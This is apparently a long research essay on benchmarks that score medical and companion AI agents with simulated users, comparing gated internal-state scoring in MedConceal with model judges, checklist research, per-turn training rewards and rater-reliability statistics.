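In real consultations, clinicians fail to address a concern after the patient reveals it more often than in MedConceal. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, analysed 4,496 visits that patients recorded at clinics for US veterans. Trained coders listened for life circumstances that mattered to the patient's care, such as being unable to afford a drug, and checked whether the clinician's plan took them into account. Plans did so for 67% of these circumstances before clinicians received feedback on their performance and 72% afterwards.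 One patient whose diabetes was getting worse mentioned that a knee injury had stopped him playing basketball. The clinician treated the knee but never discussed other ways to exercise, and five months later the patient's blood sugar had risen further. The comparison with MedConceal is rough, because real clinicians have many other things to do in a visit and nobody has told them to find one key concern. Still, MedConceal's 97% success rate after the reveal suggests that its second step, addressing the concern, is too easy to distinguish between clinicians who have enough time.

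The agents' instructions also matter a great deal. In MedConceal's other task, where clinicians only have to discover concerns, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B got patients to reveal 94.4% of them when it had up to 20 turns. When it had to guide patients to a plan, they revealed the main concern in 4.0% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first covers all of a patient's concerns and the second only the main one. But the size of the gap suggests that the model can draw out concerns and mostly doesn't try when it has a plan to promote.

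### A gate that can close again

MedConceal's statuses only move forward. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, describe a disclosure gate that can also close. They simulate people who talk to an AI companion about their troubles. Each simulated user has an inventory of things they might say, and each item has a depth: surface (facts), middle (feelings) or core (deep vulnerability). How deep the user may go depends on the highest of five gates that the companion has earned:

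| Level | Gate | Deepest material allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opening | Surface |
| 1 | Asked, or the topic came up naturally | Surface |
| 2 | The user felt heard | Middle |
| 3 | The user felt safe | Middle |
| 4 | The companion earned deep trust | Core |

After each reply from the companion, a model assigns the reply to one of eight classes, and a fixed table gives the new level:

| What the companion did | Effect on the level |
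|---|---|
| Accurately named the user's feeling or situation | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
| Kept listening steadily for another turn, without judging or pushing an agenda | Rises to 3 if it was 2 |
| Stayed steady when the user disclosed something deep or shameful | Rises to 4 if it was 3 |
| Stayed warm without any new progress | None |
| Rushed into advice | None |
| Gave a bland reply | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
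| Touched one of the user's sore points | Falls by 1 |
| Judged or lectured | Falls by 1 |

One accurate reflection can move the user from level 0 straight to level 2, but the companion cannot skip any level after that. A reply that would earn deep trust at level 3 has no effect at level 0, and getting from the opening to core material takes at least three good replies in the right order.

In one example, a woman will complain to anyone that her parents keep pressing her to meet potential husbands. She would like to have someone in her life, but she laughs the subject off until she feels heard, and only then admits it. She needs to feel safe before she will say that she isn't over her last relationship, which ended when her partner left her. Her deepest fear is that nobody will ever truly want her, and she may never say so even at level 4. If the companion begins by arguing that her parents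 mean well, it upsets her, and she hides her wish for company with a joke. If it recognises that constant pressure is exhausting, she can start to open up.

Judging or lecturing lowers the level by one and makes the user more guarded about whatever they were starting to say. Liu and colleagues call this asymmetric because a single bad reply always lowers the level, while a good reply raises it only under the right conditions. The effect on depth depends on the starting level. Middle material remains available after a drop from level 3 to level 2, but not after a drop from 2 to 1.

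A platitude can lower the user's trust more than a lecture does. At level 4, a lecture takes the user down to level 3, and one good reply can restore deep trust. A platitude takes the user down to level 1, and the companion needs three good replies to get back. Liu and colleagues chose this rule to stop a companion from earning deep trust and then keeping it with a long series of platitudes. At the lowest levels the rule has the opposite effect, because a lecture can still lower the level but a platitude does not. Liu and colleagues describe this as a defect that a later version should correct.

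Liu and colleagues used this table to produce training conversations, and the language model that plays the user learned the behaviour from them. The simulator does not run the table during a test. After a test conversation ends, a judge labels the replies, and a script works through the table to check whether the user opened up too early. In MedConceal, by contrast, a program updates the status during the conversation. The companion gate also has no "addressed" status and does not define success. Another judge scores the companion with a rubric.

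In MedConceal, "revealed" is permanent, which makes sense because a clinician who has heard that the ferry is too expensive will still know it after a clumsy remark. The patient's willingness to say more can easily disappear, though, and MedConceal represents this only weakly. A poor turn reduces the evidence for concerns that are still hidden, but a lecture does no more damage than any other poor turn. A permanent "addressed" status is harder to defend, because a patient who has accepted a plan may change their mind when they hear about another trip or another bill.

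### The argument for gating

The case for requiring a reveal can be set out as follows:

1. Patients often hold back something that determines whether a plan will work for them.
2. A clinician has to know about the obstacle to fit the plan to it.
3. The clinician will learn about it only if the patient reveals it, and the patient will do so only if the clinician makes this possible.
4. A clinician who removes the obstacle without knowing about it has been lucky or has given generic help, and a test of communication should not reward either.
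5. Therefore, a concern should count as addressed only after the patient has revealed it.

Weiner and colleagues found that 67% of the visits they analysed contained at least one sign, such as missed appointments or worsening diabetes, that something in the patient's life might be interfering with care. Clinicians asked about only 55% of these signs.

Fitting the plan to the patient also seems to help. When clinicians took the relevant circumstance into account, the problem had improved four to six months later in 73% of the cases with a known outcome, compared with 46% when they did not. One patient's diabetes had worsened because thieves had twice taken the medication from the entrance to the patient's building. The clinician asked why the patient's blood sugar had risen, learned about the thefts and had the medication sent to the clinic's pharmacy instead. Generic advice probably would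 not have solved that problem. The percentages come from an observational comparison, though, and patients whose problems are easier to plan around may also be easier to treat.

Patients sometimes reveal relevant circumstances without being asked. In the same recordings, patients volunteered 821 of them, more than a quarter of the total, and clinicians' questions brought out the other 2,164. *Covert audio recording of the clinical encounter to identify learning needs* reports a similar result from 51 visits to trainee paediatricians. The trainees asked about six of 50 warning signs. Only eight relevant circumstances came to light, and families volunteered four of them. Neither study can count the circumstances that nobody mentioned, so patients may still hold back a great deal. MedConceal deliberately focuses on concerns that patients do not volunteer. This is reasonable for a difficult test,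 but it means that its reveal rates do not estimate how often clinicians miss things in practice.

Liu and colleagues checked their gate against 999 conversations between real people and an AI companion. Deep material tended to come up after a gate had opened, more than it would have if the companion's replies had been in random order. It is much less clear whether the companion's progress through the gates predicted how deep the person eventually went. The estimated effect was 0.49 when one judge labelled both sides of the conversation together, but 0.15 when separate calls to the judge labelled each side, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.345. Most of the apparent relationship seems to have come from how the judge labelled the conversations. These were Chinese conversations with a companion, so they are weak evidence about medical consultations, but they are a reason for caution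 about claims that people open up only when a listener has earned it.

MedConceal offers some support for the worry about luck and guessing. In the discovery task, GPT-5.2 with eight turns submitted at least one correct concern in 54% of cases even though, according to the simulator's record, the patient had revealed none. Han and colleagues treat these matches as guesses. But the judge that checks the submitted concerns was supposed to accept one only if the patient had said something explicit to support it, so some of these cases may be real disclosures that the record missed. In those cases, a strict gate would withhold credit that the clinician had earned.

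### Three hard cases

Suppose the clinician begins by telling the knee patient that first appointments are by video and cost nothing. This solves the patient's problem, but the concern is still hidden, so it cannot count as addressed. The words "cost" and "travel" may increase the overlap enough for the patient to mention the problem, and the clinician would then need about three more turns to get credit for the solution already offered. If the patient only says "Great, thank you", the clinician fails.

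This result is wrong as a measure of whether the patient got help, but defensible as a measure of whether the clinician can find out what is troubling someone, because the same opening would do nothing for a patient who was afraid of surgery. However, a benchmark with many different concerns already limits the value of any one generic offer, which will help only the patients whose concern it addresses. The gate is most useful against an agent that recites every common obstacle and its solution to every patient. Even so, a clinic that can afford to remove a barrier for everybody should probably do so, and a test that gives no credit for this could push developers towards agents that ask more questions than patients need.

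The benchmark's target plans create a related problem. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician can fail by finding a sensible alternative to the plan a case specifies. In their example, a patient who cannot afford the emergency department accepts urgent care instead. This may not count as a success, even though the clinician has asked, listened and helped.

A patient may also get help with a problem they don't mention in the conversation, perhaps because they find money embarrassing to discuss. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, tested one way to provide such help in a randomised trial of 452 visits. Before the visit, patients answered a questionnaire about difficulties that might affect their care, and software looked for warning signs in their records. In the intervention group,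 clinicians saw this information when the visit began. They took the patient's circumstances into account 57.7% of the time, compared with 50.1% in the control group.

This shows that a clinician can learn about an obstacle without drawing it out in conversation, a possibility MedConceal rules out by keeping such information off the chart. It does not show that asking is unnecessary, since the clinicians who had the information also asked about more of the warning signs (59.4% compared with 50.2%). Knowing in advance seems to have led to more discussion, but the patients' problems did not improve more often than in the control group. A test that treats conversation as the only source of information will miss part of what an agent with access to patients' records could do well.

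In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a conversation can still go well if the user never mentions some items in the inventory, because the companion doesn't have to resolve them all. In MedConceal, by contrast, a conversation always counts as a failure if the patient keeps the main concern private.

Requiring several turns after the reveal prevents a single clever sentence from passing the test, but it also delays success for an expert who gives a complete answer in two turns. Suppose the patient says that the ferry is too expensive, the clinician offers a video appointment, the patient agrees, and the clinician confirms the time. If the minimum really is three turns after the reveal, this conversation has not yet succeeded. The additional turns must still look like good help, even though there is nothing left to solve, and a turn like "See you on Tuesday" might well score too low and interrupt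 the required run.

### Checklists and experienced doctors

Medical schools encountered a similar problem decades ago. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates perform a task at each of a series of stations. At many stations, an actor called a standardised patient plays a prepared case while an examiner fills in a checklist. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, argued that these checklists give more experienced doctors too little credit. Examiners' overall ratings did reflect experience.

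Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, looked for an explanation in how doctors interview. They filmed 42 people, split equally between medical students, trainee family doctors and experienced family doctors, in two 15-minute interviews each, and classified everything they said. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the experts said. A checklist that counts questions gives no credit for much of the rest, such as summaries, explanations and expressions of empathy. But only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers concluded that simple counting could not capture expertise. MedConceal's ten features improve on such a checklist by giving credit for explanation and empathy.

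Later work suggests that the original claim is less general than it first appeared. Wood and Pugh pointed out that it rested mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They compared checklists with rating scales at 27 stations in exams for internal medicine trainees. Ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station, and both rose equally at 13. However, their most senior candidates were in the fourth year of specialist training, so the results do not show how doctors with decades of experience would score. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores*, a study of an undergraduate exam in Rwanda, found that the two kinds of score were strongly correlated but that overall ratings distinguished better between candidates.

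The choice of checklist items matters a lot. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) took checklists of about 20 items for six cases and had four clinicians pick out the items that helped to decide between competing diagnoses. They then compared the full and shortened checklists using the results of 155 medical students. The shortened checklists were more reliable (0.92 compared with 0.80), and their items distinguished better between strong and weak students. Students can complete the other items out of habit, without thinking about the patient.

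Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, likewise argue for checklists that focus on the essential parts of a task and give the most important parts more weight. Rescoring a final-year exam with simpler weights changed the decision for only 3% of candidates, but they estimate that these were about 30% of those near the pass mark.

By these standards, MedConceal is right to give each case one main concern, because that concern is supposed to determine whether the plan will work. Its delay after the reveal is more like an item that candidates complete out of habit, because the clinician has to keep producing good turns whether or not the patient still needs them. A designer could still require the concern to be revealed but let the conversation succeed as soon as the patient agrees to a plan that deals with it. The simulator would then have to recognise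 a real solution from a single reply, which is harder than counting turns.

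## The case for the internal state and the case for the judge

An obvious argument for scoring an agent by the simulated user's internal state is that the simulator knows what the user is hiding and a judge does not. But this treats two separate choices as one. A designer chooses whether the scorer knows the hidden concern, and also whether it scores the agent during the conversation or afterwards. All four combinations exist:

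| | Knows the hidden concern | Does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores during the conversation | The Cognitive User Simulator, which checks the user's concerns after each agent turn | MedConceal's turn evaluator |
| Scores afterwards | A judge with a grading note that names the concern | A judge who reads only the transcript |

MedConceal's place in this table is surprising, given how much its simulator records about each patient. According to Han and colleagues, the turn evaluator receives the clinician's current turn, a few recent turns and any unanswered question from the patient, but not the hidden concern. The concern enters the calculation afterwards. Its category adjusts the weights in both formulas, and the reveal step also uses word overlap with the concern. The evaluator may still infer the concern from what the clinician says about it.

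In the same benchmark's discovery task, a judge model checks clinicians' lists of concerns against the patient's profile, which includes what the patient was hiding. Since a designer can show the profile to a judge, access to the hidden concern is no reason to prefer scoring by the internal state.

A score computed during the conversation can change what the user says next. A merchant who has become more willing can sound more interested, and the agent can respond to that. A judge who comes in afterwards cannot affect the conversation but can take later turns into account. Suppose the knee patient agrees to a video appointment on turn 5 and admits on turn 8 that there is no internet connection at home. On turn 5 a scorer sees only the agreement, while a judge with the complete transcript can discount it. A simulator could also correct its state on turn 8, but only if its rules let a concern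 move backwards, which MedConceal's rules do not allow.

### A warm manner and a low success rate

Another argument for the internal state is that it depends less on an agent's manner than a judge's verdict does. In MedConceal's eight-turn test, the judge gave GPT-5.2 1.95 out of 2 for empathy and human clinicians 1.44, but GPT-5.2 successfully dealt with the main concern of only 7.7% of patients, compared with 42.7% for the clinicians. The judge also rated GPT-5.2 higher for explaining the reasons for treatment (1.98 vs. 1.72), problem-solving (1.22 vs. 0.80) and giving advice that patients could act on (1.66 vs. 1.16). A developer who relied on any of these marks would choose GPT-5.2 over the clinicians.

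The human clinicians and the five AI systems rank in almost unrelated orders on empathy and success. The rank correlation is −0.14 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). Most of the mismatch comes from the humans, who rank last on empathy and first on success. Among the AI systems alone, the correlation is 0.5, though five systems are too few to conclude much from.

This disagreement doesn't show which measure is right, because Han and colleagues asked the judge how empathetic the clinician was, not whether the clinician dealt with the patient's obstacle. A fairer test would give a judge the profile and ask about the obstacle, then compare both its answer and the simulator's with real patients' decisions, which MedConceal doesn't have.

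Judges' scores can also diverge in this way when no internal state is involved. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested nine agents that use software tools to answer requests. Model judges scored both the quality of each dialogue and whether the agent met each request. The two scores ranked the agents quite differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.23. MedConceal's gap between empathy and success may therefore come mainly from measuring two different things.

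An agent's manner can also affect the simulated user's internal state. In MedConceal, emotional responsiveness is one of the ten features that move a concern from hidden to addressed, and in SAGE a pleasing reply can directly raise the user's emotion score. GPT-5.2's low success rate suggests that warmth is not enough in MedConceal, but that is because of how Han and colleagues designed the state, and another designer could easily build one that rewards charm.

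### Discovering a concern and guessing it

A clinician can name a patient's worry correctly without having heard about it. A doctor who reads that a patient keeps missing appointments may suspect a problem with money and be right. MedConceal's discovery task shows how often this seems to happen, because it records what patients revealed separately from what clinicians put on their lists:

| Clinician | Concerns patients revealed | Concerns correctly listed | Cases with a correct entry but nothing revealed |
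|---|---|---|---|
| Human clinicians | 55.8% | 41.1% | 22.7% |
| Same conversations, list written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.8% | 64.6% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.2, 8 turns | 24.7% | 41.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, up to 20 turns | 93.4% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, up to 20 turns | 94.4% | 47.1% | 1.3% |

The human clinicians and GPT-5.2 listed the same share of concerns, so a judge who counted only correct entries would rate them equally. But the simulator's record shows that patients revealed more than twice as much to the humans. GPT-5.2 listed 41.1% of all concerns when patients had revealed only 24.7% to it, so at least two in five of its correct entries were concerns with no recorded disclosure.

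Some of these entries may come from disclosures that the simulator missed, not from guesses. The second row of the table also suggests this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the lists for the human clinicians' conversations, it found 64.6% of the concerns, more than the simulator had recorded as revealed.

The internal state can miss whether a clinician takes in what the patient says. In longer conversations, patients told Qwen-3.5-9B nearly everything, but its lists contained almost none of it. By reveal rate, it would be one of the two best clinicians in the benchmark, because that measure counts whatever the patient said, even if the clinician didn't notice it or write it down. Part of the problem may be the list-writing, which is a separate step for the AI systems. Still, mentioning the ferry fare does little for a patient whose clinician has forgotten it by the end of the conversation.

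Han and colleagues also report a stricter score that credits a listed concern only if the patient revealed it during the conversation. The score requires both the simulator's record and a judge to match the wording, and it measures discovery better than either alone.

### Finding the turn that helped

The simulated user's internal state changes from turn to turn, so a developer can see when an agent made progress and use this in training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the whole conversation gets a single score, the good and clumsy replies in it get the same credit.

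*EIBench* deals with this by moving credit between the replies in a conversation. Let *A* be the usual credit, which depends on how the conversation's final score compares with other attempts at the same scenario. For each reply, the method also calculates a small reward *r* from the change in the simulated user's state:

*r* = ½ × (fall in negative emotion) / 100 + ½ × (rise in relationship) / 100

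credit for the reply = *A* + 15 × (*r* − average *r* in the conversation)

A reply that lowers negative emotion by 6 points and raises the relationship by 4 has an *r* of 0.05. If the conversation's average *r* is 0.02, the reply gets 15 × 0.03 = 0.45 in extra credit. Because the formula subtracts the average, the extra credits within a conversation add up to zero.

The small model Qwen3-8B scored −22.4 on the benchmark before training and +22.4 afterwards. When the developers trained it on the final score alone, without the per-turn reward, it reached only −4.9. The score fell most, from +43.5 to −6.2, in scenarios where the user seeks comfort after a misfortune. Keeping the per-turn reward but not subtracting the average gave +10.0, so the result also depends on how training uses that reward.

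This is good evidence that per-turn scores help with training, but little evidence on whether they should come from an internal state or a judge, because both versions in the comparison used the simulator's state, one after each turn and the other only at the end. The developers also measured the effect on the same benchmark that supplied the rewards. The fully trained model improved from 73.5 to 80.1 on EQBench3, a separate test scored by a judge, but *EIBench* does not report how the version without per-turn rewards did on that test.

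A judge can supply scores for individual turns too. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, trained models for emotional support with one language model playing the user and another judging each reply. The judge's scores update three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, which represent the user's unmet needs for different kinds of empathy. The distance from having every need met is

*d* = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)

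and the reward for a reply is the amount by which *d* falls. If the needs are 6, 8 and 0, the distance is 10. A reply that reduces the 8 to 2.5 brings the distance down to 6.5 and earns 3.5. Rewarding the change instead of the current distance means that a poor reply doesn't get credit for the good ones before it. The larger model Qwen3-32B scored 68.9 on an emotional-support benchmark before training, 73.6 after training with one reward per conversation and 84.2 with *MICA*. Here the judge writes the internal state, so the result supports turn-by-turn scoring without favouring one side over the other.

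Chong and colleagues track an agent's progress by having a judge read the finished log and decide which grading notes the agent had achieved by each turn. They summarise the resulting curve by the average progress per turn and by the area under the curve, which is larger when progress comes early. In a task about finding a reminder, the small model mistral-nemo and GPT-5 both averaged 0.20 per turn, but the area was 0.88 for mistral-nemo and 0.61 for GPT-5. Mistral-nemo had used its tools straight away and asked for clarification afterwards, while GPT-5 had asked first.

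A designer would want the clinician to ask the knee patient questions before recommending treatment. A measure that rewards early progress would favour a clinician who recommends treatment immediately, unless a grading note gives credit for finding out about the travel problem. A simulator that raises the patient's willingness after every concrete proposal would have the same fault.

### Equal totals, different patients

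The human clinicians and Doctor-R1 had the same success rate in MedConceal but often succeeded with different patients. Both succeeded in 63 of the 300 cases, compared with about 55 expected if their successes were unrelated. A human's success with a patient is therefore a weak predictor of Doctor-R1's success with the same patient, and replacing either with the other would turn success into failure for some patients.

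Some of the split results may be luck. The comparison uses one conversation per patient on each side, and a second attempt might have gone differently. But the clinicians' behaviour also differed between successes and failures:

| Who succeeded | Cases | Turns probing for concerns: human / Doctor-R1 | Turns reassuring or instructing: human / Doctor-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 63 | 16.8% / 10.7% | 32.1% / 61.4% |
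| Only the human | 65 | 19.2% / 0.8% | 33.2% / 89.4% |
| Only Doctor-R1 | 65 | 6.0% / 12.6% | 42.9% / 60.2% |
| Neither | 107 | 5.7% / 1.3% | 55.3% / 89.8% |

Human clinicians probed in about 17–19% of their turns when they succeeded and in 6% when they failed. Doctor-R1 probed in 11–13% of its turns when it succeeded and in about 1% when it failed. Han and colleagues call the pattern in Doctor-R1's failures "prescribe-before-probing".

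Doctor-R1 probed less in the conversations where it failed, by count as well as by percentage. It probed about 1.4 times per conversation in the cases where only it succeeded, but only about once in every six or seven conversations where only the human succeeded. Its failed conversations were much longer, since a success ended the run, but extra turns of reassurance at the end would lower the percentage of probing turns without lowering the count.

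The turn evaluator labelled 75.9% of Doctor-R1's turns as showing moderate or strong empathy, compared with 23.4% of the humans' turns, so a judge who looked for empathy would have missed the problem. A judge who counted questions about the patient's worries would have found it without the profile, because the pattern is visible in the transcript. The internal state supplied the list of successes and failures, which gave a reason to look for the pattern.

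### A more assertive salesperson

Zhang and colleagues seem to have found a clear case of judges rewarding the wrong thing. They trained Qwen3-4B to make sales calls to simulated merchants using two methods. One taught the model to imitate a version of itself that could see the merchant's hidden concerns. The other gave credit according to the merchant's final decision and the changes in willingness along the way. When they removed the second method, the judges' average score for proactivity rose from 3.11 to 3.23 out of 5, but the share of merchants who accepted fell from 46.3% to 38.7%. The researchers describe the resulting style as "overly aggressive".

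A developer who looked only at proactivity would have kept the worse sales agent. But the same judges' scores for communication fell from 3.25 to 2.85 and their scores for logic fell from 3.56 to 2.98, so the average of all three dropped from 3.31 to 3.02. The proactivity score was misleading by itself, but the judges' other scores did reflect the problem.

In the same merchant task, Zhang and colleagues tested five large models from different companies. Judged proactivity and acceptance rank them in the same order, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the top to GPT-4.1 at the bottom. The two measures diverged when the researchers removed a training method that had directly rewarded acceptance, the change one would most expect to lower acceptance. This divergence is a good reason not to train or select agents on a single judged quality, but a weaker reason to distrust judges in general.

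### What a judge can take into account

A designer has to choose the variables of the simulated user's internal state before the conversation starts, but a judge can answer an open question about whatever happened. This flexibility helps most when the agent does something sensible that the designer didn't expect.

MedConceal's single target plan is an example, since a conversation that settles on urgent care instead of the emergency department may count as a failure. The published success rule refers only to the concern, so the target plan presumably affects the outcome through features such as how well the clinician explains why the recommended treatment is necessary. A judge could assess directly whether the agreed plan is medically sound and whether the patient can follow it. The designer could also add urgent care to a list of acceptable plans, but would have to anticipate it and every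 other reasonable alternative.

This freedom is risky because a judge who sees a relieved patient and a friendly clinician might approve a dangerous substitute, such as urgent care for symptoms that need an emergency department. A fixed target plan prevents a clinician from succeeding by negotiating the treatment down to whatever the patient will accept. Judging alternatives well takes medical knowledge, so the judge should probably be a clinician, or at least a model that clinicians have checked on this kind of decision.

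Unsafe advice is a stronger case for the judge, because MedConceal's success rule has no variable for it. Han and colleagues had a model screen 100 of Doctor-R1's consultations and 100 of the human clinicians' for clearly harmful or inappropriate advice. It flagged one of Doctor-R1's and three of the humans'. These numbers are too small to show that either is safer, and no clinician reviewed the flags. But a conversation with such advice could still count as a success under the rule, so a benchmark of this kind needs a separate safety check.

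People also respond to things that may barely affect a simulated user. When human volunteers compared pairs of models in *EIBench*'s scenarios, the two Gemini models did better than they had with the simulated users. Based on a sample of the dialogues, *EIBench* suggests that people liked phrases such as "let's figure this out together", which put the model and the user on the same side. Several volunteers also found it unnatural when Kimi-K2.6 included an inner monologue in its replies. A designer could add a variable for such things once somebody has noticed them, and people's verdicts are one way to notice them.

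### How reliable judges are

Researchers often measure how well two scorers agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Model judges agree with humans most when they have specific criteria. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, gave human graders and six model judges the same written rubrics. The judges' kappas with the humans ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 over 1,712 decisions. In *ToolTurns*, where the judge decided more generally whether the agent had met the user's request, kappa was 0.68, and for the quality of the dialogue it was 0.53.

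*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) found a similar difference in clinical exams with simulated patients. On the exam checklist, a model judge and human evaluators agreed moderately across 14 stations, with a coefficient of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. At stations where the candidate only had to talk to a patient, the coefficient was 0.85. On the naturalness, fluency and coherence of the dialogue, the human raters barely agreed with each other, with coefficients between −0.13 and 0.13. A model cannot closely match human raters who disagree with each other, though this part of the study covered only 12 dialogues.

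These results favour a judge who knows the hidden concern. "Did the clinician find out that the patient cannot afford the ferry?" is much closer to a checklist item than "Was the clinician empathetic?" The hardest part may be deciding whether the advice fits the patient. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three doctoral students and a model rated responses to people who held false beliefs about health. The model's overall ranking was fairly close to the students' (rank correlation 0.72), but agreement was weakest, both between the model and the students and among the students themselves, on how well the response drew on the person's situation.

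Judges are more dependable for ranking agents than for giving them exact scores. Three model judges in *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) agreed on 94.1% of their decisions about multi-turn dialogues, and each pair put the tested models in almost the same order, although one judge was 3–4 percentage points more lenient. The judges could agree because they make the same mistakes, but another study compared a model judge with people. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), independent human raters compared conversations in pairs, and their ranking of 150 conversations had a correlation of 0.85 with the judge's.

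Scores near the top of a scale cause a further problem. *ES-MemEval* (2026) compared a model judge with people on emotional-support dialogues from two versions of the same system. For one version they gave identical scores 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. For the other they did so 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.19. The human raters had given nearly everything high marks. If two raters each give the top mark to 91% of dialogues, they will agree on about 84% of them by chance. Actual agreement of 86.7% is then only a small improvement:

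(0.867 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.19

*ES-MemEval* used a weighted version of kappa, so this only illustrates the effect. The effect also applies to MedConceal's empathy scores. In the eight-turn test, three of the five AI systems scored between 1.90 and 1.95 out of 2, which makes them very hard to tell apart.

A single human judge is often a poor standard. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The raters had not taken part, and the researchers asked them to imagine being the person who wanted a recommendation. They estimated reliability as the share of variation in the ratings that came from real differences between conversations. For one rater it was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for how human the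 recommender seemed. With *k* raters, their formula for the reliability of the average amounts to

*R*ₖ = *k* × *R*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *R*₁)

where *R*₁ is the reliability of one rater. With about five raters, satisfaction reached 0.69 and humanness 0.41. To reach 0.75, which Müller and colleagues take as the boundary of good reliability, a researcher would need seven raters for satisfaction and 22 for humanness.

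The raters also had trouble rating different qualities separately. Those who thought a conversation was good tended to rate it highly for accuracy, trust and usefulness. A judge's five scores may therefore provide much less information than five independent scores would.

Chong and colleagues recommend running the same model judge five times and taking the majority answer. This removes random variation between runs, but it is not equivalent to asking five people, because any consistent bias in the model, such as rating long, gentle replies higher, will affect every run. In one of their airline tasks, the repeated runs disagreed noticeably on only two of 20 attempts. This shows that the judge was consistent, which is necessary for being right but does not guarantee it.

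### Outside raters and the person in the conversation

All of these comparisons test whether one outsider agrees with another, but the person who had the conversation may see it differently. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 200 conversations between 11 people and language models. After each conversation, the participants went through it turn by turn and recorded how they had felt, what the model had done and what they would have preferred. They also compared three replies for each turn: the original, a second attempt by the model and one they wrote themselves.

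Three outsiders then tried to predict the participants' preferences in seven of the conversations. They chose between two replies at a time and were right between 50% and 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best of 11 language models was right 64.6% of the time over all 200 conversations. Five of the models tended to rank the replies in the opposite order to the participants. However, the participants knew which reply was their own and may have favoured it for that reason.

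All 11 models were 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points better at predicting how participants described the original model's behaviour than at predicting what participants had wanted. An outside judge may therefore be fairly good at recording that a clinician asked about money but worse at determining whether the patient welcomed the question.

Lubrano and colleagues gave the models each participant's mood before the conversation and the results of psychological questionnaires, but most models did no better overall. This is a reason to doubt that a judge with a profile will understand the user. But the profile covered general traits and mood, not what the participant wanted from that conversation, so a profile that names a specific hidden concern could still help.

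Participants are not a perfect standard either. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) used a language model to rate empathy in 237 conversations with chatbots that encourage physical activity. The study found differences in empathy between chatbot versions and concluded that users benefited from the extra empathy, even though they may have struggled to notice it. A clinician's words can likewise affect a patient in ways that the patient's opinion of the clinician doesn't reflect, so a researcher may need to measure both.

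The *AttuneBench* results are also relevant to simulated users, because a language model that updates a patient's trust or willingness is predicting how a person would react to a reply, and models often got that prediction wrong. A designer can decide that a certain reply earns an invented patient's trust, since no real person exists to contradict it. But once a developer uses the score to predict how real patients will respond, the simulator's state should be checked against participants, just as a judge's verdict should.

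## Who decides when the state changes

Han and colleagues define success in MedConceal by the simulated patient's internal state "rather than by a separate final judge". This is accurate in the narrow sense that no judge reads the finished transcript to decide whether the clinician succeeded. But a language model scores every clinician turn during the conversation, and those scores determine whether the patient's main concern counts as addressed.

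### From a question to a status

Suppose the clinician asks the knee patient, "Would anything make it hard for you to get to an appointment?" The turn evaluator (gpt-5-mini in the main experiments) gives the question ten scores and labels the clinician's intent. If the clinician seems to be reciting the benchmark's own categories of concern, the label blocks any reveal on that turn. Otherwise, a program combines the scores with the word overlap, updates the evidence and compares it with the threshold.

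| Step | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Setting the formulas' weights, before any test | A fitting procedure, using labels from an automated pipeline |
| Scoring the clinician's turn and labelling its intent | The turn evaluator, a language model |
| Updating the evidence and changing the status to "revealed" | A program |
| Writing the patient's reply | The language model that plays the patient |
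| Scoring later turns, to see whether they address the concern | The turn evaluator again |
| Changing the status to "addressed" and reporting success | A program |

The program only does arithmetic, but the weights it uses also come from machine judgments. These weights determine, for example, how much an empathetic turn helps the patient open up. Han and colleagues fitted them to labels that an automated pipeline had assigned to turns (pseudo-labels), not to observations of real patients. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but its results still depend on the pipeline's labels for when a patient should open up.

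Small differences in the evaluator's scores can change when the patient reveals something. Suppose the question has a reveal probability of 0.60, which would raise the evidence from zero to 0.21, just over the threshold of 0.20. If the evaluator had given a feature with a weight of 2 a score 0.1 lower, the probability would be 0.55 and the evidence 0.19. The patient would then keep quiet about the ferry for at least another turn.

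The evaluator also scores the clinician's turn before the patient replies, so it marks a concern "revealed" based on what the clinician said, even if the patient hasn't mentioned it yet. "Ready to be revealed" would be a more accurate name.

### What changes when the judging moves inside

Judging one turn at a time is a much narrower task than judging a whole consultation. The judge only has to decide something like whether a question invites the patient to share worries, and model judges tend to agree with people more when the criteria are specific. The simulator also logs every score, so a critic can find the turn on which the status changed and dispute that decision.

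Liu and colleagues had a similar reason for using a model only to label the companion's replies, while a fixed table set how deeply the user could disclose. They expected that a model controlling depth would let it rise with the emotional tone of the conversation, even if the companion had not earned deeper disclosure.

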